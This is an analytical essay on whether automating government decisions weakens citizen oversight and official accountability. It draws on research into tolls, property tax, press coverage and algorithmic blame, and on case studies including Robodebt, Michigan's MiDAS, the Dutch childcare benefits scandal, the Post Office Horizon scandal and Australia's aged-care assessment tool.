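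People who don't recognise a benefit as government policy are unlikely to hold officials responsible when it goes wrong. Automation could increase their number. If an agency uses its own data to find eligible families and pays them without an application, more families will get the money. But parents who never applied may not know what they should have received or which agency to ask.

Policy feedback research also contains the best counterexample to the idea that reliable government makes people passive. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) found that Social Security helped turn older Americans into some of the country's most active citizens, and that they mobilised when politicians threatened their benefits. The payments had arrived dependably for decades, and they gave people money, time and a strong reason to care what Congress did.

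Campbell's pensioners were defending the size of their pensions, though, and there is little reason to think they also checked the calculations. People can be very active in politics and still overlook a small mistake in their monthly payment. Reliable automation might therefore reduce how often people check individual decisions, where most faults first show up, without affecting voting or campaigning.

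### Contentment, ignorance and resignation

Someone who doesn't complain about a wrong decision may be content, and so never look for mistakes. She may not know that she could challenge the decision, or even that there was one. Or she may know both and expect to lose.

In the earlier invented example, the complaint rate among people an agency had wronged fell from one in ten to one in twenty. Contentment, resignation or ignorance could each explain the fall. Suppose that at first half of the people wronged noticed the error, 40 per cent of those knew how to challenge it, and half of those thought it worth trying. One in ten would then complain (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), and halving any of the three numbers would reduce the rate to one in twenty. Contentment mainly reduces the share who notice the error, and resignation mainly reduces the share who think a challenge worth trying. Ignorance can reduce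 the share who notice or the share who know how to challenge.

An agency could tell them apart by checking a random sample of its decisions, finding the people it had wronged, and asking them why they hadn't complained. Without research like this, we have to rely on indirect evidence for each route.

The evidence that contentment makes people less watchful is strongest for tax, where people put less effort into a form that somebody else has mostly completed. This shows that convenience reduces effort, but only suggests that a good track record would do the same. The case is weaker for welfare benefits, because in the surveys described earlier, more people were concerned about AI in welfare than had heard of it.

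Other evidence suggests that people stay quiet about benefits decisions because they know too little about them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists failures that directly limit people's ability to contest an algorithm's decision: no notice of the decision, a poor explanation, or too little information about how to appeal. British welfare seems to have had some of these problems. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) quotes the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, who found that the basic function of its automated systems "remains a mystery in many cases". He added that this fuelled misconceptions and anxiety, so people who didn't understand the systems were not necessarily happy with them.

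Resignation fits Soss's interviews and the earlier experiment, in which people felt less in control of government after reading about AI. It may often come from underestimating the chance of success. *Half of disability benefits appeals won in tribunal court* (BBC Shared Data Unit, 2019) reported that about half of the people who went to a tribunal over a refused disability benefit in the UK won. These appeals weren't about automation, and people who reach a tribunal probably have stronger cases than those who give up. But a claimant who thinks that only 5 per cent of challenges succeed could still be far too pessimistic. The woman in the earlier example believed this, so she valued a check at only €5, well below its €30 cost. If half of challenges succeeded, the check would be worth €50.

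The surveys show little sign that poorer or less educated people are more likely to give up. Among Americans who thought the algorithm's refusal of benefits was unfair, 23.5 per cent of those with household incomes below $50,000 said they would probably take no action, compared with 24.4 per cent of those on $100,000 or more. The figures were 26.5 per cent for people with no education beyond high school and 22.7 per cent for graduates. For the job rejection, graduates were more likely to say this, at 61.2 per cent against 53.6. Treyger and colleagues have less confidence in comparisons between such small groups, so these differences may mean little. In the German study, neither income nor education predicted interest in taking part.

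This probably reflects the limits of surveys more than actual equality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that money and time may matter only once people have to spend them, and answering a question about a hypothetical meeting takes neither. A cleaner and a lawyer may be equally determined to appeal, but the lawyer can write the letter in her lunch hour, while the cleaner may have to lose a morning's pay to get advice.

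The reasons for silence also probably differ between groups. Contentment is most likely among employees with simple tax affairs, whose prefilled returns are usually right. Ignorance extends well into the middle class, as Mettler's homeowners show. Resignation is most likely among people on means-tested benefits, who deal with agencies often and have the most to lose from a mistake, so their silence is especially weak evidence that the software is working.

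## How government behaves when citizens look less

Even if people complain less once software makes the decisions, the agency may behave much as before, because officials also answer to auditors and courts, and many would rather get decisions right whether or not anyone is watching. The strongest evidence that lower attention changes what government does comes from studies of automatic payment, in which many Americans pay road tolls and property taxes without having to think about them. These studies show how officials behave when fewer people are looking, but they can't show what happens when software decides, because humans still set the rates.

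### Tolls that drivers stopped noticing

Economists have suspected since at least 1848, when John Stuart Mill was writing, that governments can tax more heavily when people don't notice what they pay. Milton Friedman helped introduce automatic deduction of American income tax during the Second World War, and later regretted it because he thought it had helped government grow. The suspicion was hard to test because places with less visible taxes differ in many other ways, and a government may choose less visible taxes because it already wants to spend more.

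In *E-ZTAX* (2009), Finkelstein found a better test in electronic toll collection, which charges drivers' accounts as they pass through the toll plaza. American toll roads, bridges and tunnels adopted it at different times between 1987 and 2005, and some had still not adopted it by 2005. She collected toll histories for 123 of them, covering 50 years on average. She compared how fast each one's toll grew before and after the change, using the others to account for nationwide toll trends over the same years.

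Drivers who paid electronically knew much less about the toll. In 2007, Finkelstein surveyed 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. Of those who had paid electronically, 85 per cent got that day's toll wrong, compared with 31 per cent of those who had paid cash. An earlier survey of people who regularly used the Hudson River crossings found a similar gap, 83 per cent compared with 40 per cent. People choose how to pay, so the two groups might have differed anyway, but adjusting the Massachusetts figures for age, education, local income and the value of the car barely changed them.

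The electronic payers who got the toll wrong mostly guessed too high. In Massachusetts they overestimated it by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. So they had lost track of the price, rather than relaxed because they thought the road was cheap.

After a facility introduced electronic collection, its toll grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have, compared with normal growth of 2 per cent. Drivers switched gradually, and electronic payment levelled off after about 14 years at around 60 per cent of the total. Finkelstein estimates that by then tolls were 20 to 40 per cent higher than they would have been with cash alone. The increases came more often but were not much bigger.

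She also looked at elections. State and local governments usually appoint the authorities that set tolls and keep some influence over them. Where drivers paid cash, toll increases were about 75 per cent lower in state election years than in other years. She found no sign of this restraint under electronic collection. The change was clearest in years when voters elected only the legislature, and weak when they also elected a governor. Even so, this result bears most directly on accountability, because it suggests that the authorities had become less afraid of voters.

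The authorities chose when to install the system, so something else could have pushed up tolls at the same time. Finkelstein checked the likeliest candidates:

- **Building work.** An authority might install electronic collection as part of a costly modernisation. Allowing for building projects at 115 of the facilities made no difference to the result.
- **Money trouble or congestion.** Either could lead an authority to raise tolls and change how it collects them. But traffic, revenue and tolls showed no unusual movement in the years before the switch.
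- **Convenience.** Drivers might accept a higher toll because they no longer have to queue. About half of the bridges and tunnels had at some point stopped collecting tolls in both directions and begun collecting in one, which halved the number of stops. Tolls hardly rose afterwards.
- **The cost of the equipment.** Authorities recover it within a few years, and it would more naturally explain a single increase than a steady climb.

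None of these would explain why the election-year restraint disappeared.

The higher tolls don't prove that officials were exploiting drivers, though. Drivers also became less responsive to the toll when deciding whether to use the road, and even a well-meaning authority might then charge more, for instance to control congestion. Finkelstein couldn't find out what happened to the extra money, which may have gone on better roads. Over the whole period, tolls rose by 2 per cent a year while prices rose by 4.2 per cent, so some of the increases may just have kept up with inflation.

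A minor result from Finkelstein's study is relevant to whether sending people information restores their attention. Some toll authorities mail drivers a monthly statement automatically, and others only on request. Finkelstein found no clear difference in how far tolls rose between the two groups, but her estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

### Property tax inside the mortgage payment

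American homeowners typically pay property tax by writing one or two large cheques a year. About half of those with mortgages instead pay through escrow, in which the lender collects the tax in monthly instalments along with the mortgage and insurance, then pays the bill. For nearly half of these households, the money leaves their bank account automatically.

For *The Hated Property Tax*, Cabral and Hoxby (2012) surveyed 2,000 Ohio homeowners and compared their answers with their actual tax bills in public records. Just over half replied. After adjusting for property and neighbourhood, the study found that homeowners who paid through escrow misstated their tax by $868 more than those who didn't. Some guessed too high and others too low, so the errors roughly cancelled out on average.

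People who overestimate their tax bill should resist increases as strongly as people who underestimate it accept them, so it isn't obvious why that sort of ignorance should raise taxes. Cabral and Hoxby explain it with a model of a referendum, a common way of changing property tax rates. Voters choose between the existing rate and a new one, but officials decide which new rate goes on the ballot. If voters know exactly what they pay, officials have to propose something close to what the typical voter wants. If voters have only a rough idea, officials can propose something closer to what they themselves want and still win. Taxes then rise if officials want more revenue. On this account, citizens who have only a vague idea of what a government does can lose control of it even if they don't think well of it.

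To test this, Cabral and Hoxby compared tax rates in areas with more and less escrow. A simple comparison could mislead, because lenders may require escrow from borrowers they consider unreliable, and those borrowers may live in places with unusual taxes. So the researchers looked for a cause of escrow unrelated to the area. Some national banking groups run large businesses sending out mortgage bills, so adding the tax costs them little, while others do hardly any of this work. A homeowner is therefore more likely to have escrow if the bank branches in her county belong to a group with a large billing business. The researchers counted only groups that did at least half of their business outside the state, since these are unlikely to have set up a national billing operation because of one county's taxes. They then used only the differences in escrow that this measure predicted.

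Where escrow was more common, taxes were higher. An extra 10 percentage points of mortgage holders with escrow raised the tax rate by about 0.3 per cent of a home's value, when the average rate was 1.15 per cent. On a $200,000 house, that adds $600 a year to a bill of $2,300. (The abstract of the 2015 revision mistakenly reports a decrease.)

This estimate seems too large to be accurate. The simple comparison, without the banking measure, gives an increase of only about $48 on the same house. Cabral and Hoxby attribute the gap partly to poor data. The Census Bureau had filled in 57 per cent of the answers about escrow using those of nearby households, and errors of this kind make a real effect look smaller. They also expected unmeasured differences between areas to hide some of the effect. Both explanations are reasonable, and the larger estimate hardly changes when they allow for income,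 house prices and many other characteristics of the area. But they compared different places at one time rather than following the same places as escrow spread, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The property tax study has one advantage over the toll study. Lenders count the tax when they decide how much someone can borrow, so buyers face it when they choose a house, whether or not they will later pay it through escrow. Escrow shouldn't change what people will pay for a house, so politics is the likely reason for the higher tax rates.

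American voters have also repeatedly revolted against the property tax and forced legal limits on it, most famously in California in 1978. According to *Why do People Hate the Property Tax?* (2013), a short summary of the research, Cabral and Hoxby think the tax's visibility helps explain these revolts. Between 1970 and 2000, property taxes fell from 3.3 to 2.5 per cent of national income while other taxes rose from 28.9 to 35.5 per cent. This fits their argument, but one visible tax is weak evidence, and people had other reasons to dislike it, such as having to pay it all at once.

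### When newspapers and auditors look harder

Other researchers have studied politicians who come under more or less scrutiny. Energetic and scandalous politicians both attract reporters, so simply comparing those who get a lot of press with those who get little would not isolate the effect of scrutiny. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) instead uses how well congressional districts match newspaper markets. A newspaper writes more about a member of Congress if many of its readers live in her district. Where people buy a paper depends largely on local economies, while district boundaries are political, so the match varies for reasons unconnected with the member's conduct.

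Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applies the method to American state politics. For each newspaper, he multiplies its share of newspaper sales in a district by the share of its readers who live there, then adds up the results. In one western Wisconsin district, the Eau Claire paper has 63 per cent of sales and 53 per cent of its readers are local, which gives a score of about 0.33. In a neighbouring district, most people read Minnesota papers, whose readers nearly all live outside the district. Those papers add only about 0.04 to the district's score, so voters there read a great deal about politicians who don't represent them.

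Snyder and Strömberg found that where newspaper markets matched congressional districts poorly, the press covered representatives less and voters were less able to name them. These representatives also did less for their districts. They testified less often at congressional hearings and voted with their party more, and their districts received less federal money. Myers found that state legislators who got more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the views of their typical voter.

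The match between papers and districts isn't entirely random. *Information and accountability*, a Harvard blog post on the congressional study, points out that it tends to be poor in big cities, particularly near state borders, and where politicians have drawn contorted districts to suit themselves. Representatives in those places might behave differently regardless of coverage. Myers found that voters in well-matched districts knew more about their own legislator but no more about politics in general, so they don't seem to follow public affairs unusually closely. He also found that coverage increased incumbents' electoral advantage, so more scrutiny doesn't simply lead to more politicians losing their seats.

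Brazil provides stronger evidence because the federal government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. Starting in 2003, it audited how the selected municipalities had spent federal money and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Where auditors had found two corrupt violations, publication before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news.

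That shows voters punishing politicians for what auditors found. Two later studies looked at how politicians behaved. Ferraz and Finan reported in 2011 that mayors who could stand for re-election misused 27 per cent less money than mayors in their final term. In 2018, working with Eric Avis, they found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent, which they attributed mostly to fear of legal action rather than of voters. Officials seem to respond to the chance of exposure, whether or not it comes from citizens.

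### From a toll to a wrongful refusal

Any driver can check a toll by reading the sign, and because drivers of similar cars pay much the same, one commuter or reporter can complain on behalf of all of them. Only the claimant sees a wrongful refusal of benefits, and they may not recognise the mistake. Tolls rose even though anyone could look them up, so it would be surprising if officials took more care over errors that hardly anyone can find.

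However, unlike a toll authority, which gains from every increase, an agency gains nothing from many of its mistakes. The examples of tolls and property taxes suggest that inattention lets officials do more of what they already wanted to do, which for a toll authority means raising money. A benefits agency may want to stay within its budget and avoid the expense of testing its software. The inspection game described earlier predicts neglect for the same reason.

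If so, the errors that go uncorrected should mostly be those that favor the agency. The agency has reason to look for people it has overpaid, because the losses come out of its budget, but nothing in its accounts flags a family it has underpaid. None of these studies tested this, but auditors could do so by comparing how long overpayments and underpayments go uncorrected.

The studies also provide little evidence on whether reliable decisions make citizens look less, because, like the research on prefilled tax returns, they examine the effects of convenience rather than of a long record of correct decisions. The amount of inattention matters too. Most electronic payers in the surveys didn't know the toll, yet tolls took more than a decade to rise by 20 to 40 per cent. A small fall in complaints about benefits might change an agency's behaviour too little to measure.

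### Whether the algorithm takes the blame

Officials who expect to be blamed for wrong decisions have a reason to avoid them. Legal scholars have worried that algorithms weaken this reason. The law professor Harry Surden describes a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score she ignored. Following the score is safer for her, because she can cite it if the decision turns out badly.

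In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the public thinks this way. In their first study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that she had followed or overruled advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

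Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants blamed her about 9 points more when she had followed its advice than when she had decided alone, and about 6 points more when she had overruled it. Blame did not differ significantly when the advice came from a probation officer instead of the algorithm. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. These effects were small, and they made no difference to whether people would vote for her.

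In a second study with 1,423 people, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. People who strongly trusted experts blamed the judge more for overruling the algorithm, while those who distrusted experts tended to excuse her. Some evidence also suggested that people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm because they thought she should have used her own judgement. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this last result because it depends on assumptions they couldn't check in the experiment.

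By contrast, a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), found that people who handed a decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who handed it to another person. The two results may be compatible, because Ozer's judge only took advice and still made the decision, so participants had an obvious person to blame. When an agency automates fully, no judge or clerk decides the individual case, which is closer to the laboratory experiment. The judge experiment would be worth repeating with a benefits agency and no human involved in the case.

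Officials may also defer to an algorithm because they expect less blame for mistakes, even if the public would blame them just as much. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright thinks the judges expected less blame for a wrong decision if the algorithm had recommended it.

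The experiments also covered only one kind of mistake, the visible kind, such as when a judge releases someone who goes on to kill a pedestrian. Ozer and colleagues couldn't test the opposite mistake, jailing someone who would have caused no harm, because nobody can ever prove that it happened. Benefits decisions have a similar imbalance, since a payment to a fraudster can end up in the newspapers but a refusal to an honest claimant rarely does. An official who worries about blame therefore has a reason to prefer software that refuses too many people.

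### Agency, supplier and software

The judge in the experiment made a single decision alone, but most automated decisions involve many people, each responsible for a part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about ordinary bureaucracy. With software, a private company is also involved, since agencies often can't afford to hire the engineers to build their own, and the company may treat its methods as a trade secret.

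Suppose a program wrongly stops a disabled man's home care. The caseworker says she only entered his details. Her manager says the agency bought an approved product, and the supplier says the program did what the contract specified, using data and cut-off points chosen by the agency. The official who wrote the contract has moved to another department. The minister says she doesn't interfere in individual cases. They could all be telling the truth, but none of them has explained why the man lost his care.

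In Bovens's terms, the forum can't find an actor whose conduct covers the whole decision. People filling in a survey can blame both the judge and the algorithm, because they lose nothing by blaming one more party. A court or parliamentary committee has to work out who could have prevented the mistake, which may require records that the supplier won't release. Green worried, as described earlier, that the blame would then fall on the junior official who approved the decision, but it is just as possible that nobody would be blamed.

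Suppliers sometimes lose business when their software is criticized. Ozer and colleagues report that several places dropped their contracts for COMPAS and PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, or decided not to sign new ones, as the public scrutinized the programs' accuracy and bias. But both products were well known, and a fault in an obscure benefits program may never receive that much attention. Cancelling a contract also doesn't help people the software has already misjudged unless someone at the agency is responsible for reopening their cases.

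## Cases in which automated errors lasted for years

In Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain, public bodies relied on software to accuse people of fraud or of owing money, and a huge number of the accusations were wrong. Official inquiries, audits and court judgments have since reconstructed much of what happened. If citizens pay less attention when software seems reliable, the people affected would be expected to have trusted it and kept quiet, at least for a while. A newer Australian system, which decides how much help older people get at home, is still in dispute, so complaints about it can be followed before anyone knows who was right.

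### Robodebt

Centrelink, the agency that pays most Australian welfare benefits, calculates each fortnight's payment from what the recipient earned in those two weeks. The tax office has only the total an employer paid her, often for a whole year. A scheme that began in 2015, later known as Robodebt, compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with the tax office's totals. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply payslips or other proof, Centrelink spread the tax office's total evenly over the period and billed her for any overpayment this appeared to show. After the scheme moved online in 2016, software did most of this without an official checking.

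In an invented example with simplified rules, a recipient's benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $6,500. Then she finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000. Her employer's record gives the whole year as her period of employment, so the software divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job. On that income her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100), or $50. The software therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and bills her for $5,850 even though she owes nothing. Centrelink often added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the bill to $6,435.

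Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but it gives wrong answers for casual workers, students and people who move between work and benefits, who are the people Centrelink deals with.

Nobody can give a single error rate. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected money from about 381,000 of them. *Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of a book on automated government, puts the number of people at over 600,000, which seems to include members of the class action whose debts weren't based on averaging. An unlawful debt could still be roughly the right amount, so the number of people billed the wrong amount is unknown.

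The government's own lawyers spotted the problem first. Lawyers at the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging incomes didn't fit the law, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The proposal that went to cabinet left out their advice.

Recipients complained publicly within months of the online launch. By January 2017 they were collecting their stories on the website #NotMyDebt. *Technology and Public Law* describes callers waiting on hold for eight hours. The Commission found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated that year. It also found that the minister responsible abused his power by using recipients' personal information in the media to discourage criticism.

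Some complaints succeeded. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging income alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal doesn't publish decisions at that level, and the government didn't appeal to a higher level, where decisions are published, so Centrelink could go on averaging everyone else's income. When recipients began to sue in 2019, Centrelink recalculated their debts. It had claimed more than A$2,700 from Deanna Amato but found that she owed A$1.48 once it had her actual pay records.

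Amato's case went ahead anyway. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful, days after it had stopped raising debts by averaging alone. The concession came more than four years after the scheme began and nearly three years after the complaints reached the newspapers.

The Commission thought automation made things worse, and called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an investigation of automated decisions about jobseekers, repeats the passage. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but they had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At its height, the new system sent about 20,000 letters in a week.

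### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan made a very similar mistake. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $46 million program that searched for discrepancies in claims. According to *Technology and Public Law*, the agency laid off staff and set the program to treat any discrepancy as evidence of illegal conduct. Claimants who sued said the program also spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who lost her job in the second month could seem to have been working while she drew benefits.

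When the program found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a short list of questions with about ten days to answer. The questions often went to an online account that she had stopped using when her benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. If she didn't reply, the program classified the case as fraud. She then had to repay the benefits with interest and pay a penalty of four times the amount, so a $2,000 overpayment became a $10,000 debt before interest.

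The agency treated a failure to answer its questions as an admission of guilt, although many people didn't answer because they hadn't seen the questions. Some first heard of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

In a review finished in 2017, the agency re-examined 40,195 findings of fraud that the software had made alone and judged 85 per cent of them wrong. (*Technology and Public Law* gives 93 per cent, which comes from an earlier batch of about 22,000.) Officials had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false, though some of the claimants had received too much through an honest mistake. Human involvement may have helped, unless officials got the clearer cases, but with 44 per cent of their findings wrong, officials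 weren't much of a safeguard.

Claimants and their lawyers drew attention to the errors. Several of them, backed by the auto workers' union, brought a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and a few months later the agency stopped relying on the software alone for decisions. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed not to use the automated functions without human review, to reverse some of the findings, and to issue refunds.

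Compensation took much longer. In a separate class action, the state argued that the claimants had sued too late, because it counted the deadline from the date of notices that some had never seen. Michigan's Supreme Court largely rejected this argument in 2019, and in 2022 it ruled that people could claim damages from state agencies for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million in January 2023. MiDAS had brought in over $60 million in four years. About 1,100 of the people it wrongly accused had filed for bankruptcy.

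### Dutch childcare benefits

A self-learning system did only part of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the case people most often blame on an algorithm. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, write in an opinion article attacking the Emirates' plan for agentic AI that such a system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The scores did not determine whether anyone had committed fraud or how much they owed. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this information was unlawful and discriminatory.

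The debts were so large because the tax authority and the courts read the law as all or nothing. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state was supposed to pay €11,000 and the parents €1,000. If the parents could document only €800 of their share, the authority reclaimed all €11,000. Under a proportionate rule, it would have reclaimed only a fraction of that.

Officials then enforced the rules harshly. They refused ordinary payment plans to parents they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. They also investigated whole childminding agencies at once and stopped payments to clients before establishing whether any particular parent had done something wrong. About 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven lost their benefit this way in 2014. That investigation began with human suspicion of the agency, so those families could have been ruined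 even without a risk model.

Parents objected from the start, and some hired lawyers. In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority told her superiors that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. They set her memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman reached much the same view in August 2017. Parents who appealed kept losing, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

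Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws eventually forced action by continuing to pursue the case. A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later.

The judges in these Dutch cases had the parents' papers but ruled against the parents because they thought the law left no choice, not because the software seemed reliable. The case is therefore weak evidence about automation, though it is good evidence of how long a government can ignore complaints.

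### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, a program from the Japanese company Fujitsu, kept the accounts of Britain's post offices but didn't decide anybody's case. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon calculated that a branch should have more cash than was in the till, the government-owned Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference and often treated it as theft. *Technology and Public Law* counts 736 wrongful prosecutions between 2000 and 2014. Some of the defendants, including a teenager and a pregnant woman, went to prison.

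Nobody knows how often Horizon got a branch's accounts wrong, and the rate may well have been low. If 12,000 branches balanced their accounts every month and the software showed a false shortfall in one account out of a thousand, it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still produce 144 false shortfalls a year. Most subpostmasters would never see one, and could truthfully say that the system worked for them.

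Subpostmasters affected by the errors did complain. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in the Welsh town of Llandudno, reported unexplained shortfalls from 2000 and refused to cover them, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Subpostmasters had no way to check this until the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009 and they began to organise.

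By 2013 the Post Office had strong reason to believe the subpostmasters. That year a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without mentioning bugs he knew about. The Post Office wound down its prosecutions, but it didn't tell most of the people it had already convicted. It then fought a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters until December 2019, when the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single act in May 2024, a few months after a television drama had made the scandal famous.

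A change in English law made the false evidence harder to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The repeal took effect as the Post Office was finishing installing Horizon.

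A defendant only has to point to some sign of a fault to challenge the presumption, but the error logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Seema Misra, who was pregnant when she went to prison, asked for more of Horizon's data several times before and during her trial in 2010, and judges refused. The Ministry of Justice took evidence in early 2025 on changing the presumption, which had helped to convict the subpostmasters, but Parliament had not replaced it by the end of that year.

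### A live case in aged care

When older Australians apply for government help at home, an assessor visits them and enters their answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Separate algorithms then set their level of funding and their priority in the queue. The national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it is not a learned model. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have been unable to override either result. A Senate inquiry heard that the government made that decision before its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had meant it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

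The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include internal notes under which a human "assessment delegate" formally decides the classification but must use the methods that the rules prescribe, so she can't change the result she signs for.

Money for aged care is limited, and the department's standard method is supposed to share it out consistently. If assessors could change the result, two people with the same needs might get different help depending on who visited them. But a standard method also makes the same mistake for everyone with an unusual condition.

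Complaints came quickly. On 9 February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked the aged care minister in parliament whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). In March the minister still insisted that complaints were minimal, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation, which Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

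iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by July. Many people had asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse, and had then received a lower level of support. The department says that assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If assessors kept up that pace, well under 1 per cent of people asked for a review. A minister might fairly call that minimal if complaints were a reliable measure of errors.

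The outcomes of the reviews suggest that citizens don't stop watching. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so they found for the older person in 59 per cent of the cases they decided. That isn't the tool's error rate, because people with a strong case are the most likely to ask for a review. Another 215 people withdrew their requests. Some may have got a better result by another route, and others may have given up or died.

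When results were wrong, the department suggested that assessors had entered the wrong information, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. This will be true in some cases. It also matches Green's prediction that a junior person with no power over the outcome would be blamed.

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) lists its main findings: the department had run the system unreasonably, had not explained to the public how answers turn into results, and had failed to follow two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and letting people seek review of them, and the other on a body to audit them. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that Anderson criticised the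 department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, to whom the system had assigned a wait of ten or eleven months.

Anderson did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so its error rate is still unknown. The department pointed to 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and to the assessments of 2024–25, but he replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His overall judgement, quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, was that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system is fair and consistent.

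Assessors have not yet regained the power to overrule the tool. The health minister announced a three-month review in June, but it left out human oversight, according to *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026). The Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but the lower house had not passed it by July. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review in the first half of that year. A Senate committee has since also called for an override, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a rewritten news item that may not be accurate.

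The first three of the four links worked much better than people worried about public inattention would expect. Within six months, people had noticed the problem and complained, and an ombudsman was investigating. But a year after the change, assessors still had to accept the tool's results.

### Who kept quiet

In all these cases, some of the people affected complained early, but officials or courts didn't believe them or didn't act. That is close to the opposite of the claim that citizens stop speaking up because a system seems reliable.

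Some victims did stay quiet, though, a few of them because they trusted the computer. Subpostmasters have described covering the first shortfalls from their own savings because they assumed they had made a mistake, and some Robodebt recipients assumed the government's figures must be right. About 88 per cent of the people with unlawful Robodebts paid something (381,000 of 433,000), but this is poor evidence of trust because Centrelink took some of the money from tax refunds and benefits without asking. In Michigan, much of the silence came from people who hadn't seen the accusations against them and so couldn't dispute them.

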